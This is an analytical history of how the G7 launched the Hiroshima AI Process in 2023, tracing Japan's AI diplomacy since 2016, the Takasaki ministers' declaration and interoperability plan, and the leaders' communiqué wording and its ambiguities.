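# The Launch of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process in 2023

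## How generative AI reached the G7 agenda: public statements and press reports

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of talks on generative AI among the governments of the Group of Seven (G7). Their leaders ordered the talks at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, and Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, ran them. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. The one that drew the most attention that spring was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. ChatGPT partly caused the talks, but Japan had been trying to interest the G7 in principles for AI since 2016.

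### The G7, the OECD and GPAI

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It has no treaty and no permanent staff, and its decisions are political commitments that no court will enforce. The transcript of a 2016 press conference, MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), has Germany's delegate recalling that Helmut Schmidt and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing started the group in the 1970s to coordinate on the main economic problems of the day, which then meant financial markets. (MIC is Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.)

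The G7 presidency passes to a different member each year. The member holding it sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts, which gives it a good deal of power over what the others discuss. When Japan convened G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, they had not met on information technology for 21 years, and Italy's delegate thanked the hosts for a "very courageous decision" to put digital matters on the agenda. But the presidency cannot make the others accept a text, because joint documents need every member's consent.

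The G7 relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, for analysis. In May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, a non-binding recommendation that every G7 member had accepted before 2023. Yoichi Iida, the MIC official who chaired the Hiroshima working group, lists their contents in his slides *Japan’s Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024). Under the five principles for AI systems, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five recommendations to governments cover research, data and computing power, regulation, jobs and skills, and international cooperation.

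Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) around the time of the 2018 G7 summit. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020 to run practical projects in which governments work with outside experts. The OECD hosts its secretariat.

### Japan's proposal at Takamatsu

Japan also raised AI at the Takamatsu meeting. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016), citing unnamed sources, reported that the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, would present eight principles for AI research and development and call for talks including the OECD. She did so on 29 April. The principles included human control over AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy. Takaichi said her colleagues generally supported her call for further discussion, according to a second report by The Japan Times (2016).

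At the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting, Japan seems to have won little more than agreement to keep discussing AI. An MIC official's slides, *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya 2018), state that the participating countries agreed to Takaichi's proposal that the G7 should lead international discussions with a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework in view. But the ministry's *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* lists the AI paper as distributed material, separate from the charter and the declaration. At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that the G7 should work with the OECD and others on principles for AI development. The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who spoke after her talked about data flows, internet access and connected devices, and did not mention AI.

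In July 2017, an expert group under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published draft guidelines for AI developers, by then with nine principles, written expressly for international discussion. They were mildly worded, saying that developers should "pay attention to" the controllability of their systems and "take it into consideration" that the systems will not harm users. In September 2017, the G7 ministers met in Turin, where they declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI and credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. A month later, MIC and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20, chaired that year by Japan, adopted its own in June. In *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a review for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, 上河辺 describes the G20 text as non-binding and derived from the OECD's,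 and adds that Japan had also put its own national AI principles to the G20.

It is harder to say how far the OECD Principles derive from Takamatsu. Those who trace the present work back to 2016 or 2017 are mostly Japanese officials who took part in it, such as Tsuchiya, Iida, and Teramura and Iida (2025), in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*. Transparency, safety, security and accountability appear in both the Japanese draft and the OECD text, but almost any committee on AI ethics in those years would have listed them. It is easier to show that some of the same people were involved. Iida chaired the G7 working group on information technology in 2016, the G20 digital task force in 2019, and in 2023 both the G7 digital working group and the one for the Hiroshima AI Process, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's conference profile *Yoichi Iida*. Takaichi was also back in 2023, as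 minister for science and technology policy.

### From ChatGPT to the summit

AI was still not a pressing matter in Japan. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) formed a project team on AI in February 2023. The team's draft white paper of 30 March, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), noted that the government had no plans for a 2023 edition of its national AI strategy and would instead give AI one chapter in a broader innovation strategy. The team thought this quite inadequate. The paper opened with the shock of ChatGPT, called for a new national strategy, and advised the government to use international meetings, including that year's G7 summit, to take an active part in making rules.

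Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and other European countries were considering similar steps. On 7 April, Japan's digital minister, Taro Kono, said he wanted the G7 digital ministers to discuss ChatGPT and issue a "united message" when they met in Japan at the end of the month (Reuters, in Arab News, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption*, 2023).

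On 10 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. Government spokesman Hirokazu Matsuno said they had discussed AI's merits and its risks, including privacy and copyright infringement. Altman told reporters that he was thinking of opening an office in Japan and wanted to improve OpenAI's models' Japanese. *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida*, Aaj English TV's version of the Reuters story, quotes him as saying he told Kishida about "the upsides of this technology and how to mitigate the downsides".

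A third account comes from Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, who was in the room. He wrote in *Ｇ７広島サミットを終えて* (Kihara, 2023), a newsletter to his supporters, that Kishida had wanted to hear from a developer directly and had done so before the other G7 leaders. None of the three men said that the summit had come up. Altman said at LDP headquarters the same day that he hoped Japan would play a part in rule-making, but Kono had already asked for a G7 discussion, so the idea did not come from Altman's visit.

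On 19 April, Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that "international rules need to be created" and that the leaders would discuss ChatGPT in Hiroshima. The quotation is second-hand, from a Reuters story in BusinessWorld (2023) that cited the Kyodo news agency. The story also reported that members of the European Parliament had that week urged world leaders to hold a summit on controlling advanced AI, and that the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had just started work on AI rules.

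On 25 April, Kishida said that Japan supported developing industrial uses of generative AI, according to a Reuters report published by Arab News. The G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April and agreed, among other things, to arrange further talks on generative AI.

On 9 May, Kishida met six AI specialists in their thirties and forties. Sim (2023) reported in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* that one of them played Kishida a deepfake of his own voice. Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) that Kishida announced a new expert council at the meeting and expressed concern about whether the government could keep up with the field.

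The AI Strategy Council, with eight outside members chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, first met on 11 May, for forty minutes. In the official minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), Kishida calls AI a global issue and says that Japan's position as G7 chair calls for leadership on common understanding and rule-making. English-language reports put this more strongly. Kyodo's story on Nordot treats the remark as a pledge to lead international efforts, and The Japan Times (2023) describes him as eager to take the initiative. Their reading may have been accurate, since on 15 May, four days before the summit opened, Kishida said that he wanted to drive what he called a "Hiroshima AI Process".

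### Use at home, rules abroad

In these statements, Japanese ministers called for more AI in offices and factories at home and for rules on it abroad. By 19 April, the agriculture ministry was testing ChatGPT on its online manuals for subsidy applications, the first such trial in the central government, The Decoder (2023) reported. Sim counted at least six cabinet ministers who had publicly promoted ChatGPT as a way to raise productivity. But Matsuno made wider government adoption conditional on solving privacy and security problems. Because ChatGPT produced falsehoods, Kono doubted that public offices could use it soon.

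Officials usually reconciled the two aims by saying that AI has both potential and risks and that the government must deal with both. Kishida said this on 9 May and again on 11 May, when he added that no country was going all out for promotion or all out for regulation. This answer is hard to disagree with, so it does not explain much. Kishida did give it some institutional form by telling the council that its work would feed into both domestic policy and international rule-making.

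The LDP team warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if its rules drifted too far from those of other countries. Since 2019 Japan had relied on soft law, meaning guidelines without legal force, while the EU and the United States worked on legislation. Most of the leading models came from Western companies, and AI products cross borders. The team therefore saw common international rules as a condition for using AI widely in Japan. It was even willing to consider binding law on serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democratic processes.

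A third line of thought came from an unnamed government source whom the Asahi newspaper quoted and Sim repeated. The source compared Japan to a tortoise and the countries ahead of it in AI research to hares, and said the tortoise was catching up because regulation had made the hares rest. If the government thought this way, its reasoning is hard to reconcile with a campaign for common rules, because a country that gains from its rivals' regulation has little reason to want the same regulation for itself.

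The tension mostly goes away if the rules are non-binding. Japan had proposed such rules in 2016, and at least one member of the AI Strategy Council recommended them again, within a framework of international cooperation. David Boling, an analyst at Eurasia Group, wrote in GZERO Media in 2024 that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI, but would "nudge countries, not judge countries". It is unclear from Kishida's reported remarks of April and May whether he wanted the rules to be binding.

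Wider use of AI also might not make Japan richer. One council member warned that, with AI under foreign control, more use would increase the country's deficit in information-related trade. The member said this deficit was already 4.7 trillion yen and that cloud services alone could bring it to nearly 10 trillion by 2030.

### Whether ChatGPT prompted the process

The case that ChatGPT prompted the process rests on timing and on what politicians said. The government had no new AI strategy in the works in late March, but by mid-May it had an expert council and a name for an international process. Kono asked for a G7 discussion of ChatGPT specifically. Kihara's newsletter begins with ChatGPT, then discusses the risks of misuse and copyright infringement, and presents the Hiroshima AI Process as Japan's answer to a cross-border problem. Kishida gave much the same account a year later in a speech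 at the OECD, *岸田総理大臣冒頭発言* (Kishida, 2024), saying that generative AI brought risks such as disinformation, that international governance was urgent, and that he had launched the process with that in mind.

However, the G7 had been discussing AI since the Takamatsu meeting in 2016. Iida's timeline of discussions on AI principles lists a G7 ministers' meeting every year from 2016 to 2022. GPAI also held its 2022 summit in Tokyo in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. With Japan chairing the G7 and the same official running the working group, it would have been odd if the digital ministers had not discussed AI in 2023.

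AI would almost certainly have been on the G7 ministers' agenda without ChatGPT, but it is hard to find anything in the earlier record that pointed to a separate process on generative AI, ordered by the leaders themselves. ChatGPT probably explains the subject and urgency of that process, and years of earlier work probably explain why Japan had the people and contacts to act within weeks. The ministers' draft agenda from autumn 2022 would be a good test of this. If it already included generative AI, ChatGPT mattered less than it seems.

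Public statements are weaker evidence of motive. A prime minister has an incentive to present himself as responding to a danger, and officials who have worked on an issue since 2016 have an incentive to present the result as the product of long effort. Japan's leaders may also have had motives they would not have announced. Kishida represented Hiroshima in parliament and may have liked having an international process named after the city. One council member complained that Japan was barely visible at the meetings where AI specialists gather, and leading the G7 talks was one way to change that. These are guesses, and nothing Kishida or his ministers said in public would confirm or refute them.

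Even less is known about the bargaining. Kishida had a name for the process before his guests arrived, which suggests that officials had already sounded out the other governments. But the Reuters, Kyodo and Straits Times stories from those weeks contain no comment on his plan from any other G7 government, so they don't show which governments welcomed it, which had doubts, or what Japan gave up to get it.

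## What the digital ministers agreed in Takasaki: the declaration and the action plan

On 29 and 30 April 2023, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, a city about 100 km north-west of Tokyo. Three Japanese ministers co-chaired the meeting: Taro Kono (digital transformation), Takeaki Matsumoto (internal affairs and communications) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (economy, trade and industry). They invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine, along with the OECD, the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and a research institute for South-East and East Asia. Nishimura's American counterpart in the side meetings was an ambassador at large from the State Department rather than a minister, according to *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023), published by his ministry, METI.

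The G7 digital ministers issued a declaration of 59 numbered paragraphs with five annexes (G7, 2023). It covers six themes: cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies, AI and digital competition. Ten paragraphs deal with AI, including one on generative AI. That is slightly more than any other theme received, but only about a sixth of the text, which is mostly about data, networks, submarine cables and internet shutdowns.

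Data flows were one of Japan's main goals for the meeting, according to The Japan Times, and the ministers went further on them than on AI. They endorsed a new body to help data move across borders and hoped to launch it "in the coming months". They also planned a summit on competition for that autumn, but did not set up a body or name a date for AI.

### The paragraphs on AI

The ministers began the AI section by writing that the G7's discussion of AI principles in 2016 "helped pave the way" for the OECD AI Principles. Japanese officials had been saying this for years, and now the other members had endorsed it. The claim is modest, though, and the other members gave up very little by acknowledging Japan's earlier work.

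Later in the text, the ministers made the two statements that matter most for regulation. They reaffirmed that AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based and forward-looking", to keep an open environment for AI development while reducing its risks. They also recognised that policy instruments for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members".

They had good reason to add the second. Two days before the meeting, members of the European Parliament had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI. A day later, Nishimura said that Japan hoped the G7 would agree on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation", according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). Japan partly succeeded. The ministers acknowledged a need for "agile" governance, but in the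 section on emerging technologies rather than the one on AI, and they wrote nothing against comprehensive laws. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the meeting's conclusions showed "that we are definitely not alone in this".

Both governments could accept the text because "risk-based" can describe quite different policies. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared two uses of the term. Under the draft AI Act, lawmakers sort AI systems into four classes by purpose and user, from minimal risk to unacceptable. Under the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation assesses each system by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Habuka suspects that the two share little more than the ordinary principle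 that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. That seems right, so the agreement on risk-based policy committed the G7 members to little.

The ministers saw a need to take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI "in the near term". They planned further G7 discussions, which "could include" topics such as copyright and disinformation, and wanted to draw on the OECD for analysis and on GPAI for practical projects. The communications ministry's summary, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (MIC, 2023), says the ministers agreed to plan these talks "as soon as possible", a phrase that is not in the declaration. It may reflect what people said at the meeting, or only what the hosts wanted.

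A declaration like this is good evidence of what every member could sign, but not of who asked for which sentence. Nishimura's remark is one of the few public clues to that.

### What interoperability means

The ministers wanted what they called interoperability, meaning that national rules and standards could differ but still work together, so that compliance in one country would carry some weight in another.

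Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants in Japan, Germany and the United States, and each country requires a risk assessment costing €100,000. Of that, €60,000 covers work that is much the same everywhere, such as measuring how often the software misjudges men and women and documenting the data behind it. The other €40,000 covers local questions, such as how the software fits with labour law. If no country accepts another's assessment, the firm pays €300,000. If Japan and the United States recognise the common part of the German assessment, the firm pays €100,000 in Germany and €40,000 in each of the other two countries, or €180,000 in total.

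The three countries can keep different rules. In this example, Germany might forbid the software if its error rates for men and women differ by more than two percentage points, the United States might allow five, and Japan might only make employers disclose the figure. The firm can use one measurement for all three. But if German regulators compare error rates while American regulators compare the shares of men and women whom the software recommends, the firm has to test twice and loses much of the saving, even though both countries would say they require "fairness".

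The ministers used the word "interoperability" without defining it. Eleven weeks later, an OECD analyst explaining the idea to a UN internet forum group still had to borrow her definitions from work on privacy law (Caira, 2023, *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*). The ministers did define "tools for trustworthy AI" broadly, to include regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and "assurance techniques", meaning ways of checking AI systems. They wrote that such tools can make assessments of AI systems comparable, but did not promise that any government would accept another's assessments.

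### The action plan

The fifth annex is a one-page action plan on interoperability. In its first point, the G7 ministers resolved to support the role of interoperable tools in promoting trustworthy AI. The plans themselves are in the other four points.

The ministers committed to raising awareness of international work on AI technical standards, helping people learn how to take part in it, and encouraging the adoption of the results. Experts and companies write these standards through standards development organisations such as ISO, and the ministers wanted the private sector to lead the work. They said in the declaration that small firms, start-ups and academics in particular should take part more.

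The plan's next item was a workshop or round table for experts and innovators from G7 members. They were to discuss subjects including risk management frameworks, auditing and "potential certification schemes", as well as what stops organisations from adopting trustworthy AI and how to support small firms that operate in several countries. This is the closest the plan comes to addressing the hiring-software firm's problem.

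The ministers also welcomed collaboration with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) on metrics and tools for trustworthy AI. Half a sentence here lists generative AI among the future matters on which members intended to cooperate. The ministers also sought more engagement with developing and emerging economies, so that these countries would adopt the OECD AI Principles and more countries' frameworks would work together.

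The plan has no deadlines or budget and assigns no one to carry it out. The ministers "resolve" to raise awareness, but they only "endeavor" to promote dialogue through the workshop and "seek" to engage other countries. It would be hard to say later that a government had failed to keep to the plan. Vagueness is normal in G7 texts, but the ministers could have been more definite here, since the same declaration gives a season for their competition summit.

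The plan's title also varies between versions. In English, the plan promotes interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI", while the title in the provisional Japanese translation refers to the interoperability of AI governance. METI's English summary has "tools for AI governance", and a slide by the Cabinet Office of Japan gives the English title as "between AI governance frameworks". These versions can be reconciled because the ministers counted regulatory frameworks as tools. Still, someone who read only the Japanese title would expect a plan for connecting governments' rules, while the English title alone might lead them to expect one about tests and standards. The Cabinet Office's wording could be left over from an earlier draft, which would mean that a member had asked for something narrower, but no published draft confirms this.

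### What the CSIS AI Council had asked for

Three days before the meeting opened, an industry-led AI Council published a more demanding list of recommendations for the G7 leaders in *Advancing Cooperative AI Governance at the 2023 G7 Summit* (Allen and Thadani, 2023). CSIS had set up the council in October 2022 under Julie Sweet, the chief executive of Accenture, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft (CSIS, 2023). Its members included the heads of Sony and Pfizer and several academics.

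They asked the leaders for three commitments. The first was to agree on common concepts for regulation, including a shared taxonomy of terms such as "explainable AI", "safe AI", "fairness" and "AI systems". The second was to develop and adopt technical standards together, with frameworks for recognising one another's impact assessments and safety measurements. The third was to accept common principles of good AI governance, including that rules should depend on the context of use and fit into existing law.

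The call for a vocabulary came from a worry that the same product could count as AI in one country and not in another. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had defined AI broadly enough to include a good deal of ordinary software, while British guidance was mostly about machine learning. Allen and Thadani wanted standards bodies to supply a "common ruler" for qualities such as transparency, with each government setting its own threshold. In the hiring example, countries would agree on how to measure the gap between men and women, and each would decide how large a gap to allow.

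The ministers' text overlaps with this advice on risk-based policy, sensitivity to context and international standards. It leaves out shared vocabulary and mutual recognition, the parts that would have required something of governments. The overlap is weak evidence that the advice influenced the ministers. Three days is very little time to change a text that eight delegations have to accept, and similar ideas were already in circulation. The EU and the United States, for example, had called for shared definitions of AI terms in a joint roadmap in December 2022.

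### The case for interoperability, and an objection

The main argument for interoperability is that the G7 could not have had a single law. According to Habuka, the EU and Canada favour comprehensive, binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States favour guidance for particular sectors. Allen and Thadani thought identical regulation was infeasible and perhaps undesirable because the countries have different legal traditions and values. They also argued for acting early, using electrical plugs as an example. Countries never agreed on a standard plug, and replacing all the sockets now would cost far too much.

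Their evidence on costs is less convincing. They cite a study of Google's app store, which found that after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, about a third of existing apps left the market and new apps appeared at roughly half the earlier rate. The study concerns the cost of one strict law and does not show what firms lose when several countries' laws differ. A council of large companies has its own reasons to conflate the two.

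A critic could reply that interoperability lets governments avoid their main disagreement, over whether and how tightly the law should bind AI developers. Recognising a German assessment would save the hiring-software firm €120,000, but it would not settle whether an employer may let software reject people at all. Habuka also noticed that the G7 texts do not explain how standards connect to regulation, so a firm could meet every international standard and still break national rules or be held liable. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion among officials and experts, in which one participant argued that interoperability properly applies to technical systems and the meaning of terms. For laws, the participant said, the better goal is "compatibility", and confusing the two risks presenting contested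 policy choices as technical necessities.

The objection accurately describes what the ministers did, but it is weaker as a criticism, because the realistic alternative in April 2023 was probably a vaguer declaration rather than a common position on binding law. The greater weakness of the Takasaki text is that the ministers made only limited progress even on interoperability.

### What came of the plan

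The workshop was the only definite event in the plan, and there seems to be no public record that the G7 held it. The nearest equivalent came two years later, when GPAI's new Tokyo centre ran a workshop on 28 and 29 May 2025 for more than 170 people from 41 countries. The centre's head, Yuko Harayama, had sat on the CSIS AI Council. Four of the workshop's twelve discussion groups worked on interoperability. One participant was struck by "a significant lack of interoperability" among the world's many frameworks, according to ITU-AJ's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*.

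The interoperability groups proposed a "dynamic mapping" of frameworks, including those of the OECD, NIST, ISO, the EU and Singapore. According to the organisers' slides, NICT's *GPAI Associated Project Updates*, this was needed because existing maps compared high-level principles, and practitioners who already followed one framework still struggled to find out what else another required. But the proposal does not seem to have become a separate project. According to *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, two new projects for 2026 grew out of the Tokyo workshop, one on multilingual AI and one on sharing good practice.

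The OECD made more progress. Caira's slides from July 2023 already contained a rough map in which the main risk management frameworks broadly shared four steps (define, assess, treat, govern) and differed mostly on the last. In February 2026 the OECD published guidance for companies on responsible AI, in which each step begins with a guide to the related provisions in other frameworks. An online tool for comparing frameworks, which Caira had listed as a goal in 2023, was due in mid-2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). It is doubtful how much of this the action plan caused, since the OECD had already begun the mapping work when the ministers praised it in Takasaki.

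Outreach also went ahead largely through GPAI. Developing countries' use of AI was another main theme in Tokyo, and the next workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro in May 2026, as NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026) records.

The common vocabulary is still missing. In the 2024 paper *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Socol de la Osa found that G7 members' national rules fitted well with the Hiroshima process's code of conduct, but still recommended a shared set of terms. At the April 2026 discussion, participants again asked for common taxonomies, benchmarks and assessment procedures so that countries could eventually recognise each other's assessments.

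## What the leaders agreed in Hiroshima: the communiqué and the record of the session

At the end of their Takasaki declaration, the digital ministers encouraged the G7 leaders to take note of their discussions at the Hiroshima summit, which opened less than three weeks later, on 19 May 2023. The leaders went further, ordering a working group on generative AI and naming its work the Hiroshima AI Process.

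The United States, like Japan, wanted the leaders to discuss AI. Sanger reports in *Ukraine and China will dominate G-7 summit, but a new threat lurks* that AI was not on the early agenda, but President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, began calling his counterparts to seek a common discussion after OpenAI's latest model caused alarm. American officials told Sanger that even a vague first conversation might help establish the principles that companies selling products built on large language models would be primarily responsible for the products' safety and would have to disclose what kind of data they had used for training.

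Sullivan's calls are rare evidence of what a G7 government other than Japan's wanted before the summit. They do not show that the United States asked for a working group, or whether it acted before Japan did.

### The working lunch of 19 May

The leaders discussed AI in their first session, a working lunch that began at about 1:45 pm and lasted some 80 minutes, or about nine minutes per participant. Only G7 members attended: the seven national leaders and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. According to Japan's official summary, they covered the theme of the summit, the world economy, digital matters and trade.

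The summary covers digital matters in one paragraph. The leaders confirmed that generative AI and immersive technologies, such as virtual worlds, needed governance in line with G7 values. They decided that ministers should discuss generative AI promptly, under the name Hiroshima AI Process, and report the results within the year. Kishida then asked for help in quickly setting up the new body on cross-border data and said Japan would contribute funds, but the summary mentions no funding for the AI talks.

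Kishida is the only leader whose remarks appear in the summary, so it doesn't show who pressed for the process or who had doubts. Sullivan added a little at a briefing the next morning, after a reporter pointed out that he had left AI out of his opening remarks. In the transcript, The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he says that Biden told the others about his officials' recent meeting with the heads of leading AI companies and about American work with those companies on a framework for managing risks, and that other leaders also spoke about AI. Sullivan distinguished what each country would do under its own laws from how the countries could "align approaches" internationally. He called the discussion "a good start" and said the leaders had told their teams to work out "what the right format would be" for talks on norms and standards.

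This is vaguer than the Japanese account, in which the format was already settled as ministerial talks with a name and a deadline. Sullivan may have been speaking loosely in reply to an unexpected question, or Washington may have thought the format was still open.

After the summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called AI "a new theme of this Summit" in the UK Government's *PM remarks at the G7 press conference*, and said Britain was in a natural position to lead international cooperation on it. Kishida's opening statement to the press on 21 May, given in full in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio as Chair of the G7* (2023), covered nuclear weapons, Ukraine, food, climate, health and economic security. Surprisingly, it did not mention AI, although he had announced the Hiroshima AI Process by name six days earlier.

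### Paragraph 38

The leaders issued their communiqué on 20 May. The preamble to the G7 text (2023) lists six aims on which they were already "taking concrete steps", then ten that they were "determined" to pursue, the last of which is AI governance. The digital section is the sixteenth of 21. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Documents and Materials* also lists five standalone documents from the summit, on subjects from Ukraine to food security, but none on AI. Even so, Krishna Ravi Srinivas, of the New Delhi institute RIS, wrote in The Hindu that AI had never received so much importance in such a forum. He may well have been right, since earlier forums had given it little.

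Paragraph 38 also deals with virtual worlds, child safety online and digital trade. The leaders wrote that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" with the technologies. They repeated the ministers' support for interoperability and directed "relevant ministers" to set up a G7 working group to run the Hiroshima AI Process. The group was to work with the OECD and GPAI and to proceed "in an inclusive manner". Like the ministers in April, the leaders looked to the OECD for analysis and to GPAI for practical projects. They did not specify which ministers they meant, but the working group's members were the officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting.

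The leaders suggested five topics, which the discussions "could include":

- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- responsible use of the technology

Governance could cover almost anything, and the leaders did not define responsible use, but copyright was a more specific topic. Srinivas said that lawyers and courts disagreed about whether a company may train a model such as ChatGPT on copyrighted works without permission. He thought the process could produce a common guideline allowing this, under certain conditions, as "fair use", an exception usually made for purposes such as teaching and criticism. This seems optimistic, because a G7 guideline would not bind any court, and the members would first have to agree on a question that their own copyright industries disputed.

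On transparency, the leaders did not specify what companies should disclose or to whom. The text omits the American officials' idea about training data, which would have fitted here, and their other principle, that developers should be primarily responsible for safety.

Habuka, the CSIS fellow, noticed that the G7 expressed more concern in its texts about AI producing and spreading harmful content than about problems inherent in the systems, such as unpredictability.

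In paragraph 38, the leaders did not specify what the process should produce, so it could have ended in principles, a code, a report or only talks. In the next paragraph, on data flows, they told ministers to deliver "substantive outcomes" and report back to them. They gave no such instruction for AI in the communiqué, and the duty to report results appears only in Japan's summary of the lunch.

### What changed between April and May

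The leaders took much of paragraph 38 from the ministers' declaration, which makes the changes easy to find.

| Subject | Ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Taking stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Further talks | "plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
| Who writes technical standards | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
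| Standards and binding law | no equivalent | "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| Type of regulation | "risk-based and forward-looking" | no equivalent |
| False information | "disinformation, including foreign information manipulation" | "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation" |
| Action plan on interoperability | "endorse" | "welcome" |

The first two changes made the text stronger, at least in English, but they look smaller in Japanese. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used the same word, meaning "promptly", for both "near term" and "immediately" in its slides for a June meeting, *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023). The slides also describe the April text as an agreement to set up a forum for talks. On that view, the leaders mostly confirmed and named something their ministers had already decided. But ministries are less likely to neglect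 an order from their leaders than a plan of their own.

No public source explains the other changes, so any account of them is inference. Some may mean little. The ministers wrote ten paragraphs on AI and the leaders only part of one, so the drafters may have dropped "risk-based" to save space. The EU had no obvious reason to object to the term, which it used to describe its own draft law.

Some member probably asked the leaders to add respect for legally binding frameworks, since a need for brevity would not explain an addition. The EU and Canada, which both favoured binding rules on AI, had the most to gain. The removal of "private sector-led" also suggests pressure from such a member, because a government that wants binding rules has reason not to leave standards to companies. *G7 commits devising global AI standards*, a short item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted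 the phrase about binding frameworks.

The change on false information could matter in practice. In April, disinformation was the general problem and foreign manipulation was one form of it. The leaders reversed this, so their wording, read literally, leaves out false information that people spread within their own country. They probably did not intend this, and the topics were only suggestions.

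"Welcome" usually commits a government to less than "endorse". The leaders seem to have chosen the word deliberately, because in the next paragraph they endorsed the annex on data flows from the same ministers' meeting. Japanese officials kept the distinction in MIC's slides of December 2023, where the ministers approve the action plan and the leaders welcome it. The plan already required little of governments, and the leaders now backed it less strongly than the work on data.

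### The unclear deadline

The leaders tasked ministers with establishing the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The deadline could apply to setting up the process, starting the discussions or finishing them.

The government's provisional Japanese translation resolves the ambiguity by having the leaders instruct ministers to create the process within the year. In Japan's summary of the lunch, ministers are instead to report results within the year. The communications ministry put both versions in its June slides, one page apart, without comment. The foreign ministry made editorial changes to the English and Japanese summit documents in October, but the communications ministry's December slides still had "create within the year", although the process had begun seven months earlier.

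Journalists also differed on whether the process would produce results or only begin by the end of the year. Those who reported on the lunch mostly expected results by December, including Swift, in *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*, a Reuters story that cites the summary, and Bloomberg, in *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up ‘Hiroshima Process’ to Govern AI* (2023). Several of those who worked from the communiqué expected only a beginning. Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards* said the forum would start its deliberations by the end of the year, and Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards* said the leaders would create it by then. The Japan Times said the initiative would start "later this year". Komiya and Mukherjee (2023), in *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards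 for AI*, stayed close enough to the original wording to reproduce its ambiguity. One exception was the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, which covered the communiqué but said ministers would report back by the end of 2023.

The Japanese government worked to the stricter deadline. The working group first met on 30 May, ten days after the communiqué, so ministers had already met the deadline for creating the process. The government later scheduled an interim report for about September and a final report to the leaders by the end of the year.

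### National rules in May 2023

G7 members were already making their own AI rules when their leaders agreed to discuss the subject, and the EU was furthest along. Members of the European Parliament had taken a first step on the AI Act that month, and the full Parliament was due to vote in June before negotiating with the member states, according to RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*. The rules would require companies to make sure users knew when they were dealing with AI, and would ban the use of AI to identify people in public in real time. The EU meant them to apply to American and Japanese products as well. At the summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she wanted AI systems to be safe and non-discriminatory "regardless of their origin".

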